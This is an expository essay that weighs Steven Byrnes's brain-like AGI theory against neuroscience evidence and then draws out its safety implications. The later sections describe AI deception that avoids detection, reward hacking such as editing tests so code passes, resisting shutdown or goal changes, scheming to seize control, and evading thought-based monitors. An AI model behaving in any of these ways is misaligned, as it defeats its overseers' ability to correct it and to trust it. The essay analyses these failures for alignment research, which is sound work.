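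One reason Byrnes gives, in the second post of his series, is that the cortex looks much the same all over. Areas for vision, language and movement have similar layers and cells, as we would expect if they all ran one learning algorithm on different inputs. An experiment on ferrets supports this idea. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. When light reached the brain only by that route, the grown ferrets responded to it as light, not as sound. Cortex that normally handles hearing had come to handle vision, though less sharply than visual cortex does.

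Byrnes also argues from the behaviour of newborns. If the cortex learns from scratch, it cannot yet be controlling behaviour usefully at birth, so whatever a newborn does well must come from lower in the brain. He cites evidence that this is largely true of looking and moving in human newborns. But a cortex that does little at birth could still contain inborn abilities that appear later, just as adult teeth come in years after birth without being learned.

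Byrnes also points to random wiring. Each Kenyon cell in the fruit fly receives a few inputs, drawn partly at random, and he sees similar layers in the cerebellum and hippocampus. If genes do not determine which inputs a cell receives, they cannot determine what its activity will mean, so the neurons that receive its output have to learn. This is his strongest argument for those regions, but it applies less well to sensory areas of the cortex, where inputs arrive in an orderly arrangement.

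### What the cortex has at birth

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring that evolution produced, and that AI researchers overrate learning within a lifetime. He also points out that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits. A full list would need about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

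The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing circuits. This limits how much specific content genes could put in the cortex, which supports Byrnes's theory. But genes could still put some there, because a short rule can build a useful circuit many times over. For example, a rule that connected each cell to a row of neighbouring points on the retina would produce thousands of detectors for lines and edges.

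The cortex has some order before visual experience. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) reports that newborn monkeys already have maps of the visual field across much of their visual cortex. Byrnes can accept this, since a map resembles the assumption about neighbouring pixels built into a convolutional network. Finer tuning before the eyes open is harder to reconcile with his claim that the cortex learns from scratch, but the retina produces waves of activity by itself before birth, and the cortex could be learning from those. If that counts as learning from scratch, a working circuit at birth doesn't refute the claim. To test it, researchers would have to block the waves and see whether the circuit still formed.

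Faces make a better test, because the retina's waves contain no faces. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues had staff wear masks so that the monkeys they raised never saw a face. The monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, although they developed patches for other categories, such as hands. Genes may still influence where a face patch forms, but here they were not enough to make one, or at least to keep it.

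A rival account gives development a larger role. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *a new model for neural circuit formation* describes a proposal by Dániel Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Florian Engert, who note that many animals can solve complex problems just after birth. They suggest that development wires some understanding directly into circuits, that sudden "Eureka" moments then update it, and that slower fine-tuning continues throughout life. Byrnes could reply that the newborn's abilities come from its brainstem. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to know whether a given ability survives without the cortex.

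### Counting cell types

Genes largely determine what type of cell a neuron becomes, so the number of types in a region gives some idea of how much inborn detail it contains. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. A program kept dividing the nuclei into smaller groups until it could no longer find at least three genes whose activity differed between groups. It ended with 4,998 groups, 97% of which were types of neuron.

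The researchers then located many of these types in thin slices of brain and counted how many types it took to account for 95% of the cells they had matched in each small structure. The midbrain had the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare the number of types in each region with the number of neurons there, which they take from a separate source, the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have huge numbers of neurons but reuse largely the same types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons and many types that occur in only one small area. They describe both patterns as power laws:

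number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

where c is a constant. Chen and Macosko describe the exponent k in words, as below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. To see what this means, suppose k were 0.2 in one group and 1.2 in the other. A region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

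They attribute the difference to what each subsystem has to do. A learning region can store more by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers improve a language model by adding parameters. Each inborn behaviour, however, needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

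However, the graph compares regions within one species. To show that evolution enlarges the two subsystems in different ways, researchers would have to compare brains of different sizes. Chen and Macosko make one such comparison, noting that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, mainly by adding more of the same types of cells.

Their support for Byrnes is not independent. They cite his series, credit him with inspiring the subsystem concept and thank him for help with the writing. They also thank Adam Marblestone, who helped develop the framework's 2016 forerunner and who cites the same mouse atlas in support of Byrnes in an essay for Asterisk. The review and the essay therefore count as a single interpretation of the same data.

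The data themselves are more independent. Byrnes had published his division by 2022, and Langlieb and colleagues published the atlas at the end of 2023, so he cannot have fitted his division to their data. The prediction was not very risky, though, because earlier studies had already found unusual variety in the hypothalamus, and anyone who knew how many bodily functions it regulates might have expected more.

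The counts also depend on how finely researchers divide the cells. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,205 groups of neurons in the mouse brain. The lower part of the brain had more groups than the upper part, but its groups were more closely related to one another. A stricter standard for what counts as a separate type would therefore shrink the gap in counts.

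Development could explain some of the variety of neuron types without appealing to steering. Puelles and Nieuwenhuys (2024), in *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?*, propose that the embryonic brain has about 1,250 small zones of dividing cells, each of which produces at least four or five types of neuron. That would be enough to account for all the types in the atlas. A region that grows from many such zones would have many types, whether or not each type has its own function. This explanation concerns how the types arise, so evolution could still have kept them because they were useful.

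This evidence is more about the hypothalamus and brainstem than about the cortex. Two areas with identical cell types can be wired differently, so having few cell types does not show that the cortex starts out empty.

The atlas also contains only 13 types of dopamine neuron. This doesn't rule out Byrnes's account of dopamine, which involves hundreds of separate teaching signals, because neurons of the same type can carry different signals if they receive different inputs. Thirteen types would be far too few only if every inborn job needed its own type of cell.

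### Where to draw the line

Byrnes puts most of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, on the learning side. Chen and Macosko put one of these structures, the pallidum, on the steering side. The pallidum receives much of the striatum's output, and the atlas shows that it has many cell types. If Chen and Macosko put it on the steering side because of that variety, it cannot also count as evidence that steering regions are varied. They also list the thalamus, which passes signals to the cortex, among the most varied areas, but assign it to neither subsystem.

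Some readers see an older mistake in any two-part division. In the 1960s and 1970s Paul MacLean developed, and Carl Sagan helped to popularize, the theory of the triune brain, in which evolution added three layers one after another. Byrnes admits the likeness, but the two schemes group the parts differently:

| Part of the brain | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
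| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex (most of the cortex) | Newest | Learning |

The figures in *Two subsystems* also fit gradual growth better than the addition of new layers. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain, consists mostly of cortex and striatum. It makes up 22% of a frog's brain by volume, 45% of a crocodile's, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. It makes up 77% in some parrots, so a large telencephalon is not unique to mammals.

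Even insects may have a version of the division. In flies, smell signals go to both the mushroom body, where the fly learns about smells, and the lateral horn. Byrnes compares this to the way mammals process visual signals in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus.

Chen and Macosko also reject the comparison with MacLean, partly because they think compassion, social bonding and curiosity depend on inborn drives on the steering side. Part of their evidence is that patients had feelings such as shame and despair when doctors stimulated their hypothalamus or midbrain with electrodes. This shows that activity in those areas can bring on a complex emotion, but the current may also have spread to fibres that only pass through them. In one of their examples, a patient experienced déjà vu when the electrode was near the fornix, a bundle of fibres from the hippocampus.

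### Inborn behaviour from below the cortex

A dark shape that grows larger overhead makes a mouse run for shelter or freeze. *The Superior Colliculus*, a 2022 review, reports that neurons in the deeper layers of the superior colliculus respond selectively to such shapes wherever they appear in view. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) traced escape and freezing to two groups of neurons in the superior colliculus with separate outgoing pathways. In *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) report that excitatory neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, another part of the midbrain, determine whether the mouse runs and how vigorously. The periaqueductal grey was one of the structures in which Langlieb and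 colleagues found the most cell types.

Hunger is just as clear a case. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used light to activate a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice. The mice began to eat within minutes, without being trained to associate the light with food. Chen and Macosko list similar findings for thirst, itch, nausea and social isolation. They also include the sensation of needing air, but the neurons in that study belong to the vagus nerve, which carries signals to the brainstem from the lungs and other organs.

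The evidence about faces is more mixed. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson (1991), who proposed that a simple mechanism below the cortex turns newborns' eyes towards anything arranged like a face, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. That would be an ideal example of steering, because a crude inborn detector would be enough to give the cortex the right material. However, Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not look at faces more than at other things, and concluded that looking at faces is not innate. Yoichi Sugita had found the opposite in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), so the question remains open.

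### When experience changes a reflex

Even the mouse's escape response is not wholly inborn. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022) describes mice that spent part of their early life in the dark. The escape response did not appear after a week of normal vision alone, but it did appear in mice that also saw looming shapes at four weeks old. Freezing became more common after the time in the dark. A shape on a screen does a mouse no harm, so the mice probably did not learn from it that running away helps. The exposure may instead have completed or adjusted a connection that genes had mostly laid down.

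Adult mice can also learn to ignore looming shapes that never lead to an attack. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, studied the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small area next to the thalamus that inhibits the superior colliculus. Activity in the vLGN changed after a mouse had experienced threats, and was low just before an escape. Stimulating the vLGN stopped the mice from fleeing, and suppressing it made them flee more readily.

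Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, found that mice need certain higher visual areas of the cortex to learn this restraint, but not to maintain it once learned. The lasting change is in the vLGN, which is hard to place in Byrnes's division. If the vLGN belongs to the Steering Subsystem, the cortex has trained the part that is supposed to do the training. If it belongs to the Learning Subsystem, a learned circuit is part of one of the best examples of an inborn reaction.

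His defenders can answer that inborn circuits may have adjustable settings. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and winning fights change the strength of innate drives, and they compare this to a program updating a variable. Marblestone likewise writes in Asterisk that the steering regions stay somewhat changeable throughout life, but much less so than the cortex. When a mouse becomes less sensitive to shapes overhead, one such setting could have changed.

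That answer would fail if the vLGN stored something more detailed. For example, a mouse might learn to ignore looming disks in one cage but still run from them in another, and keep doing so after researchers silenced its cortex and hippocampus. A single sensitivity setting could not explain this. The hippocampus may supply such details, since *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) reports that mice depend on it when they learn to stop fearing a looming shape. If so, Byrnes's division would survive in a weaker form, with most of the learning on one side and a little on the other.

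The cortex can also trigger escape. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022) describes pathways from the cortex to the periaqueductal grey, both direct and through the colliculus, that can make a mouse flee from a sound. This is consistent with Byrnes's theory, in which Thought Assessors let learned ideas set off inborn reactions. It would count against the theory if the cortex could make a mouse flee from the right sounds before the mouse had learned anything about them.

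## Which safety conclusions need many separate training signals?

Byrnes expects programmers to write a brain-like AGI's counterpart of the hypothalamus and brainstem by hand, and the rest of the AGI to learn from scratch. The most important handwritten part would be the reward function, the code that calculates how well things are going for the AGI.

His work on this design leads to six conclusions about safety:

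- By default, a brain-like AGI would lack human social instincts.
- Its motives would depend on a reward function that nobody knows how to write.
- Its learned goals could differ from what the reward function rewards.
- The handwritten part could not see the concepts it would need to reward.
- Thought Assessors could give programmers a way to read and adjust its motives.
- Engineers might be able to make it care about people by copying the way human social instincts work.

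The evidence about dopamine leaves three possibilities open. Every dopamine neuron might carry the same reward error. The brain might instead have one reward, but send different neurons the errors for different learned features. Or innate circuits might supply many separate targets, as Byrnes believes. A safety conclusion that holds in all three cases doesn't depend on his account of dopamine being right.

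### A machine without social instincts

Byrnes argues in his post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that specific innate circuits make people want others to like and admire them. Children crave admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. Byrnes would be much more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The desire seems to exist in every culture, yet some psychopaths seem to lack it almost entirely. He thinks a learned strategy would vary less from person to person. In rodents, researchers have found groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting, aggression and the need for company.

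Engineers are unlikely to reproduce such circuits by accident. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to pursue justice.

The example shows that this kind of learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. An AGI rewarded for making money might well learn to be polite and keep its promises. Byrnes worries that it would still be indifferent to people's welfare, so it would behave well only while doing so made money.

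None of this requires many teaching signals, because innate circuits could respond to hunger, pain and a friend's smile, add up the results and broadcast a single number. But the conclusion holds only if human kindness depends on innate social circuits, which some of Byrnes's critics doubt.

### The reward that nobody knows how to write

A small change to a reward function can completely change what an AI learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, another game-playing program. It becomes very good at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but very good at losing if a programmer swaps the two numbers. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest on how to maximize it.

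It is easy to write a program that detects a win in a game, but much harder to write one that detects honesty or kindness. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, Byrnes appeals to Goodhart's law, under which a system that optimizes a measure of what people want tends to sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. One program learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game. Having the programmer press a reward button whenever she is satisfied would not work either, because a powerful AGI might force her to press it.

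Byrnes's main example is a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose the AI gains 1 point for each lie but loses 5 if its overseers catch it, which they do 40% of the time. If the AI can't predict which lies they will catch, the average lie earns 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, and it learns to be honest. Once it can predict this, it learns to avoid the lies that would earn −4 and tell only those that earn +1. The same reward function can therefore seem to work well until the AI becomes more capable.

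Today, programmers fix such problems by switching the AI off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can plan around its programmers. Almost any long-term goal, such as curing cancer, gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A capable AI with the wrong goal might therefore hide the problem until it was too late to fix.

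Byrnes does not think this is inevitable, because an AI could also care about how it reaches its goals. For example, it could judge a plan partly by whether people would remain in control throughout. But programmers would still have to find a reward function that produced such a preference.

He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as a game score does. He now believes any behaviorist reward would eventually lead a powerful AGI to scheme, meaning it would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to take control. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he instead explores rewards that also depend on what the AI is thinking.

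The problem of choosing a reward is the same in all three dopamine cases. Feature-specific errors change how the learner uses a reward, but not what it is rewarded for. Separate training signals matter more to Byrnes's preferred solution, in which the reward depends on the AI's thoughts. This requires part of the system to read those thoughts, and Thought Assessors are his main suggestion for how to do that.

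### When learned goals and rewards differ

Even a perfect reward function might not be enough. An agent that plans ahead has to judge its plans before it receives any reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of their value. That estimate can be wrong about anything the agent has not tried.

*Reward Function Design* notes that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their innate circuits would reward them for taking it. Some people with alcohol problems take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. These choices are sensible for the person, but a programmer would not want an AGI to avoid experiences that would correct its goals, or to rewrite its reward function to match the goals it already had.

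The rewards an AI has received will also fit more than one goal. An AI that has earned rewards for helping people might want to help them, or it might just want the rewards. Its goals could also lose their meaning as it learns. *The technical alignment problem* describes an AGI that wants to do what its user wants, then discovers that the user's wishes contradict each other and change with the situation. The problem might appear only after years of good behaviour.

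Even an AGI that predicted its reward perfectly would be dangerous, because it would place a very high value on a plan to seize control of the reward signal. Programmers therefore want its goals to follow the reward in most ways but not in this one, and Byrnes does not know how to achieve that.

An AGI's learned goals can differ from its reward even if it has only one reward and one learned estimate of value, as long as it meets situations that its training did not cover. Additional training signals would not solve the problem, because each Thought Assessor could make its own mistakes about unfamiliar ideas.

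### Concepts without labels

Byrnes expects programmers to face the same obstacle as the genome, which cannot connect innate circuits to ideas that the cortex has yet to learn. An AGI might develop a concept of honesty, but its programmers would not know in advance where to find that concept in it, so they could not simply write code that rewarded it.

They could search for the concept after training, but in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against relying on this. An AGI might have millions of concepts, and some might be as hard to describe as the habits of a charismatic salesperson. The concepts would also keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check them could lose out to a less careful competitor.

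This problem depends on whether the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, not on dopamine. If the cortex had inborn concepts in known places, innate circuits could connect to them directly. Feature-specific errors would not help, because the features are learned and have no fixed labels. Many innate teaching signals would partly solve the problem, since each could train a predictor to translate learned concepts into something the innate circuits can use.

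### Reading and changing an AGI's motives

Byrnes calls this translation "ersatz interpretability". Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a trained AI, and he regards Thought Assessors as an inferior substitute, limited to questions chosen in advance. Programmers might still use them to see that an AGI liked a plan mainly because the plan satisfied the AGI's curiosity, even if they did not understand the plan itself.

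They could also change the AGI's motives immediately. Suppose the handwritten part judges each plan with the formula

valence = w₁ × curiosity + w₂ × helpfulness

where the programmers choose the weights w₁ and w₂. A plan that scores +5 for curiosity and −2 for helpfulness has a valence of +3 when both weights are 1. If the programmers raise w₂ to 3, the valence drops to −1, and the AGI abandons the plan without any retraining. Byrnes compares this to the way nausea makes even the idea of cake unappealing.

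He has suggested giving an AGI as many as 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, and training them on videos that people have labelled. But a video of Alice deceiving Bob might not teach the AGI to dislike deceiving people itself. If the assessors stopped learning after training, they could become inaccurate as the AGI's concepts changed. Programmers can trust a score only if the assessor judges new plans correctly, so the problem of learned goals applies to the assessors too.

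Engineers could build such assessors even if no brain had them. A system that learns to predict future reward can also learn to predict other quantities, using a separate prediction error for each. Whether the brain does this still matters, because if it does, we have an example of a general intelligence that innate circuits steer with the help of many separate predictors.

A single uniform error would not provide that example, although the brain might still make separate predictions, as in the PVLV model. Feature-specific errors would show which learned features made a plan seem valuable, but not whether the plan involved food, pain or helping someone. The evidence from Grove and colleagues is more encouraging because it suggests that the brain treats food and water as different kinds of reward, though it does not show that the brain has a separate training signal for every bodily reaction.

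### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes's main evidence that a suitable reward function exists comes from people. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet full of happy aliens, without anyone ever finding out. He would refuse, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would have no such reason to refuse, because its thoughts would not affect its reward.

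*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a way for the brain to produce this kind of compassion. Innate circuits in the brainstem detect faces, voices and other signs of a person, and another innate circuit then sends a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag. A learned predictor comes to trigger the same flag when someone only thinks about another person.

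The flag briefly draws attention away from the state of one's own body. During that time, innate circuits treat any feeling the cortex signals as the other person's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It makes a friend's happiness rewarding, and also an enemy's suffering.

The predictor needs its own teaching signal, or the reaction to people who are not present would fade. Byrnes describes a similar problem with an innate circuit that can detect a spider in plain view, but not one that has crawled under the sofa. Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and the learner gives a hidden spider a value of −0.6 because it seems similar. No punishment follows, so the error is 0 − (−0.6) = +0.6. If the learner corrects half of each error, the value becomes −0.3, then −0.15, and the fear soon disappears.

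Now suppose that a separate predictor learns about spiders only when one is visible, and that its output contributes to the reward. If the predictor outputs −0.6 for a hidden spider, the actual reward is also −0.6, so the error is now zero and the fear remains. Concern for absent people could last in the same way if a predictor learned about people only when they were present.

One uniform reward error could not do this by itself. The brain could stop part of the learner from changing when nobody is there, but the rest would still receive the error of +0.6 and learn a value of +0.6, which would cancel out the part that stayed at −0.6. Feature-specific errors would have the same problem, because every channel would compare its prediction with the same missing punishment.

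The proposal therefore needs separate training signals, but probably only a few. It would still work if Byrnes's estimate of dozens to thousands of Thought Assessors were much too high. The signals also don't have to be dopamine. Byrnes thinks they probably reach the predictors as dopamine from neurons on the fringes of the VTA, but the cerebellum receives teaching signals by another route.

He is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, less so about the empathetic simulation, and much less so about the particular circuit for compassion and spite. In May 2026 he released a third version of the proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he still described as a sketch.

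One reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out another difficulty. A predictor that stopped learning would become less accurate as the concepts it relied on changed. Byrnes agreed this could happen and doubted there was a direct solution, because the predictor would have no independent source of correct answers.

Engineers would also have to choose which instincts to copy. The mechanism that makes people enjoy a friend's success can also make them enjoy a rival's failure, and Byrnes does not necessarily want AGIs to seek status as people do. Even a good set of instincts might need careful adjustment. For example, an AGI might care about other AIs but be indifferent to people.

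### What depends on dopamine

The table shows how each conclusion fares under the three accounts of dopamine.

| Conclusion | One uniform reward error | One reward with feature-specific errors | Many innate teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI would lack social instincts by default | Holds if the instincts are innate, because one reward can include them | Holds for the same reason | Holds, and programmers would have more innate circuitry to reproduce |
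| Nobody knows how to write its reward function | Holds, because the reward still shapes its goals | Holds, because dividing the error does not choose the reward | Holds, but rewards could more easily depend on thoughts |
| Its learned goals could differ from the reward | Holds, because it must judge plans it has never tried | Holds for the same reason | Holds, and each assessor could also make mistakes |
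| The innate part cannot see learned concepts | Holds if the concepts are learned from scratch | Holds, because the features are also learned | Holds, but the assessors would be a partial solution |
| Thought Assessors could help people read and shape motives | Engineers could build them, but the brain would provide little evidence that they work | Much the same, because the errors do not identify innate quantities | The brain would provide an example |
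| Copying social instincts could make an AGI care about people | The general idea survives, but the current sketch needs other training signals | The same, because every channel learns from the same reward | The sketch could work as Byrnes describes it |

Broadly, the first four conclusions need only a reward function and a learner, while the last two need many separate training signals. Of those first four, the claim about social instincts also requires the instincts to be innate, and the claim about concepts also requires learning from scratch.

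The last two conclusions also depend less on dopamine than they seem to. Engineers can give an AGI many predictors whatever the brain does. People sometimes care about strangers, and it would be worth finding out why even if Byrnes's explanation were wrong. His explanation of how human compassion works depends most on the dopamine evidence, but it could still be right if the brain delivers the training signals in some other way.

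### Could people learn kindness without special circuits?

Beren Millidge, who led the work on reward bases, gives learning a larger role. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that empathy can arise without special circuits. In his account, someone who has learned that their own pain is bad will represent another person's pain in a similar way, so the other person's pain will seem bad too.

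Byrnes accepts that the two overlap and uses the overlap in his own proposal, but *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) argues that it would not last. Another person's injury does not hurt the observer, so an ordinary learner should come to distinguish other people's pain from its own, just as it would stop fearing a hidden spider. This objection is convincing if the learner gets enough practice, as people seem to. A learner that rarely had to make the distinction might keep some empathy for a long time.

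Millidge also argues that most human values are ideas people absorb from language and culture, and that innate rewards determine them only loosely. Byrnes can agree that culture supplies much of the content of these values. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes people who feel proud of wearing baggy jeans because their friends and idols like the style. The friends and idols determine which clothes are admirable, but he thinks the wearer cares because of an innate reward for approval.

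The disagreement is therefore mostly about what keeps cultural values in place. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares training an AGI to raising a child. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but the child often adopts different habits and beliefs after growing up and moving to a distant city. He expects an AGI that keeps learning to settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world, regardless of what its programmers first taught it. If Millidge is right, good early training could have more influence on the values an AGI keeps.

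In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner assume, as Byrnes does, that the cortex learns mostly from scratch and that the brain uses reinforcement learning. They describe values as "shards", each of which influences decisions in situations like those that led to reward in the past. For example, when a baby enjoys juice, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. The baby later reaches for juice when it is nearby, but might not think of it otherwise. Pope and Turner think that fairly simple innate rewards could produce human values through many such experiences.

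Like Byrnes, Pope and Turner expect learned values to differ from the reward, but they see this as a possible advantage. An AGI that came to care about people early in training might avoid experiences that would make it stop caring. Byrnes's own example of people who refuse addictive drugs shows that an agent can protect its learned values. Byrnes replies that an AGI's goals start out random, so it might begin to protect them before they were good. He also thinks that human social behaviour needs more specialized innate circuits than Pope and Turner propose.

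The dopamine evidence bears on these disagreements only indirectly. Both rival accounts could work with a single reward and feature-specific errors. If researchers found that the brain has no separate teaching signals for social predictors, Byrnes would lose his current explanation of compassion, and learned empathy would become more plausible. That finding would also weaken the claim that an AGI would lack social instincts by default.

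### Will AGI work like a brain?

All six conclusions assume that future AGI will resemble the brain by using model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to plan, and judges its plans by their expected reward. Byrnes's case depends more on this assumption than on anything about dopamine.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and argues that it works this way. Prominent researchers including Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver also expect the field to return to such systems. A company that could run unlimited copies of a successful entrepreneur for a dollar an hour would make enormous profits.

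Byrnes doubts that large language models will be the first to reach superintelligence. He argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. This makes them easier to control, because they tend to follow instructions the way people would, but it limits how far they can go beyond human knowledge. In January 2026 he wrote that they fell far short of being able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years without human help. He guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but allowed for earlier or later dates.

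He also contrasts a person who learns to drive in about a week with a self-driving project that took dozens of experts 15 years and cost $5 billion. Readers objected that the comparison leaves out the person's years of experience of the world and a century of designing roads and cars for human drivers. Byrnes accepts that a better reward function does not explain the difference. He thinks even a simple reward function could produce a highly capable and dangerous AI.

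The claim about imitation is weaker for models that also learn from rewards. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training recent language models, and that many people expect it to be critical for making them better at acting on their own. Programs trained with reinforcement learning have surpassed the best human players at Go, so imitation does not necessarily limit what a model that also learns from rewards can do.

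Byrnes's example of founding a company also describes only the models of January 2026, so it does not show that later models will fail the same test.

Some of his warnings could still apply if language models do reach AGI. He writes in *Reward Function Design* that his argument about scheming applies equally to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Developers can expect less protection from imitation as they rely more on reinforcement learning.

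### Which conclusions apply to language models?

The problem of writing a good reward function applies most directly. A developer might reward a model for writing code that passes tests, and the model might learn to change the tests so that any code passes. The difference between honesty and not getting caught also matters, because people and automated graders can reward only what they notice.

Byrnes accepts that today's language models usually respect the purpose of a request. In *The technical alignment problem*, he says that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, would not normally fix a file's memory errors by deleting all its code, although it might sometimes.

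Rewards that depend on an AI's thoughts could fail in a similar way. A penalty for thinking about deception applies only to thoughts that the system classifies as deceptive, so an AI might learn to think in ways that its Thought Assessors don't detect. Byrnes himself expects many schemes of this kind to fail.

The claim that the reward-giver has no access to learned concepts applies much less well to language models. The same reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes that developers can have one language model grade another according to written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The grader already has a usable concept of honesty, so developers don't have to find that concept inside the model they are training. But the grader can still make mistakes, and a capable model might learn to exploit them.

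Language models also lack innate social instincts, but they learn a lot about human kindness from text. The same reader suggests that this first stage of training gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning then selects among them. Developers could therefore reinforce kindness that a model has already learned.

This view fits Millidge's emphasis on learned values better than it fits the idea that good behaviour needs special innate circuits. But the reader adds that such training selects behaviour, with any values only weakly implicit in it. So a model that has learned to act kindly in familiar situations might act differently in new ones, especially if further reinforcement learning rewards something else.

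The proposal to copy human social instincts is the hardest to apply. Engineers could give a language model a separate predictor of whether its actions would hurt someone, and train the predictor only on cases where they knew the answer. In Byrnes's account, faces and voices give the human brain a reliable signal that another person is present. A language model often receives only text, so engineers would first have to find a signal that the model could not easily fake.
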